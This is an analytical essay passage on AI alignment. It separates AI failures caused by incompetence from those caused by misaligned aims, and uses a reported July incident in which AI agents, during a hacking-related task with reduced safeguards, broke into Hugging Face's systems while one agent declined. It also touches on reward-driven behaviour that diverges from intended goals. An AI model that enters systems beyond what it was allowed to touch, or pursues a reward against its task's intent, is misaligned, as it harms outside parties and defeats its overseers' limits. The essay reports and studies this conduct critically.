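After the July breach, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. This shows only that the agents were not malicious, and misalignment doesn't require malice. MIRI's imaginary cancer researcher, for example, kidnapped people without hating them. OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and concluded, according to CyberScoop, that alignment had failed as much as security had.

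Incompetence could explain part of what happened. If an agent believed Hugging Face's systems were part of the test, it was mistaken, and better judgement would have prevented the harm. But an agent that knew the systems were off limits and went ahead was misaligned, and greater skill would have made it more dangerous. One agent identified the activity as malicious and declined to take part, which suggests that at least some could tell the difference. The others could probably have reached the same verdict, though they may not have considered the question.

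The models in the July incident could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. If so, the incident supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people approve of and preferring it. It doesn't refute Barnett, who never claimed that a model's good answers about ethics guarantee good conduct. Nor was the problem an inability to express human values to a machine, which is the difficulty the older picture had led people to expect. However, the incident is a poor sample of how models behave in general, because safeguards were reduced and the task was about hacking.

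Several common arguments confuse the two kinds of harm. Sceptics sometimes say that a model that can't count the r's in "cranberry" can't be a threat. This treats incompetence at one task as evidence of incompetence at all of them, which is unsafe because models' abilities are uneven. Some people who fear AI make the opposite mistake when they cite invented court cases as a sign that machines will escape human control. An invented case is a failure to do what the lawyer wanted, and a better model would be less likely to produce it.

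A model's helpful, polite answers show that it can work out what people want, which removes one source of incompetence. They are weaker evidence about what it will do when a test score or some other reward favours something else, so optimists are wrong to treat them as proof that it is safe.

The confusion also affects what developers do. A developer that treats every failure as incompetence will try to fix it with a more capable model. That should mean fewer invented court cases, but unless the developer also improves the model's aims and the controls around it, the next attack on a company like Hugging Face would be more skilful.
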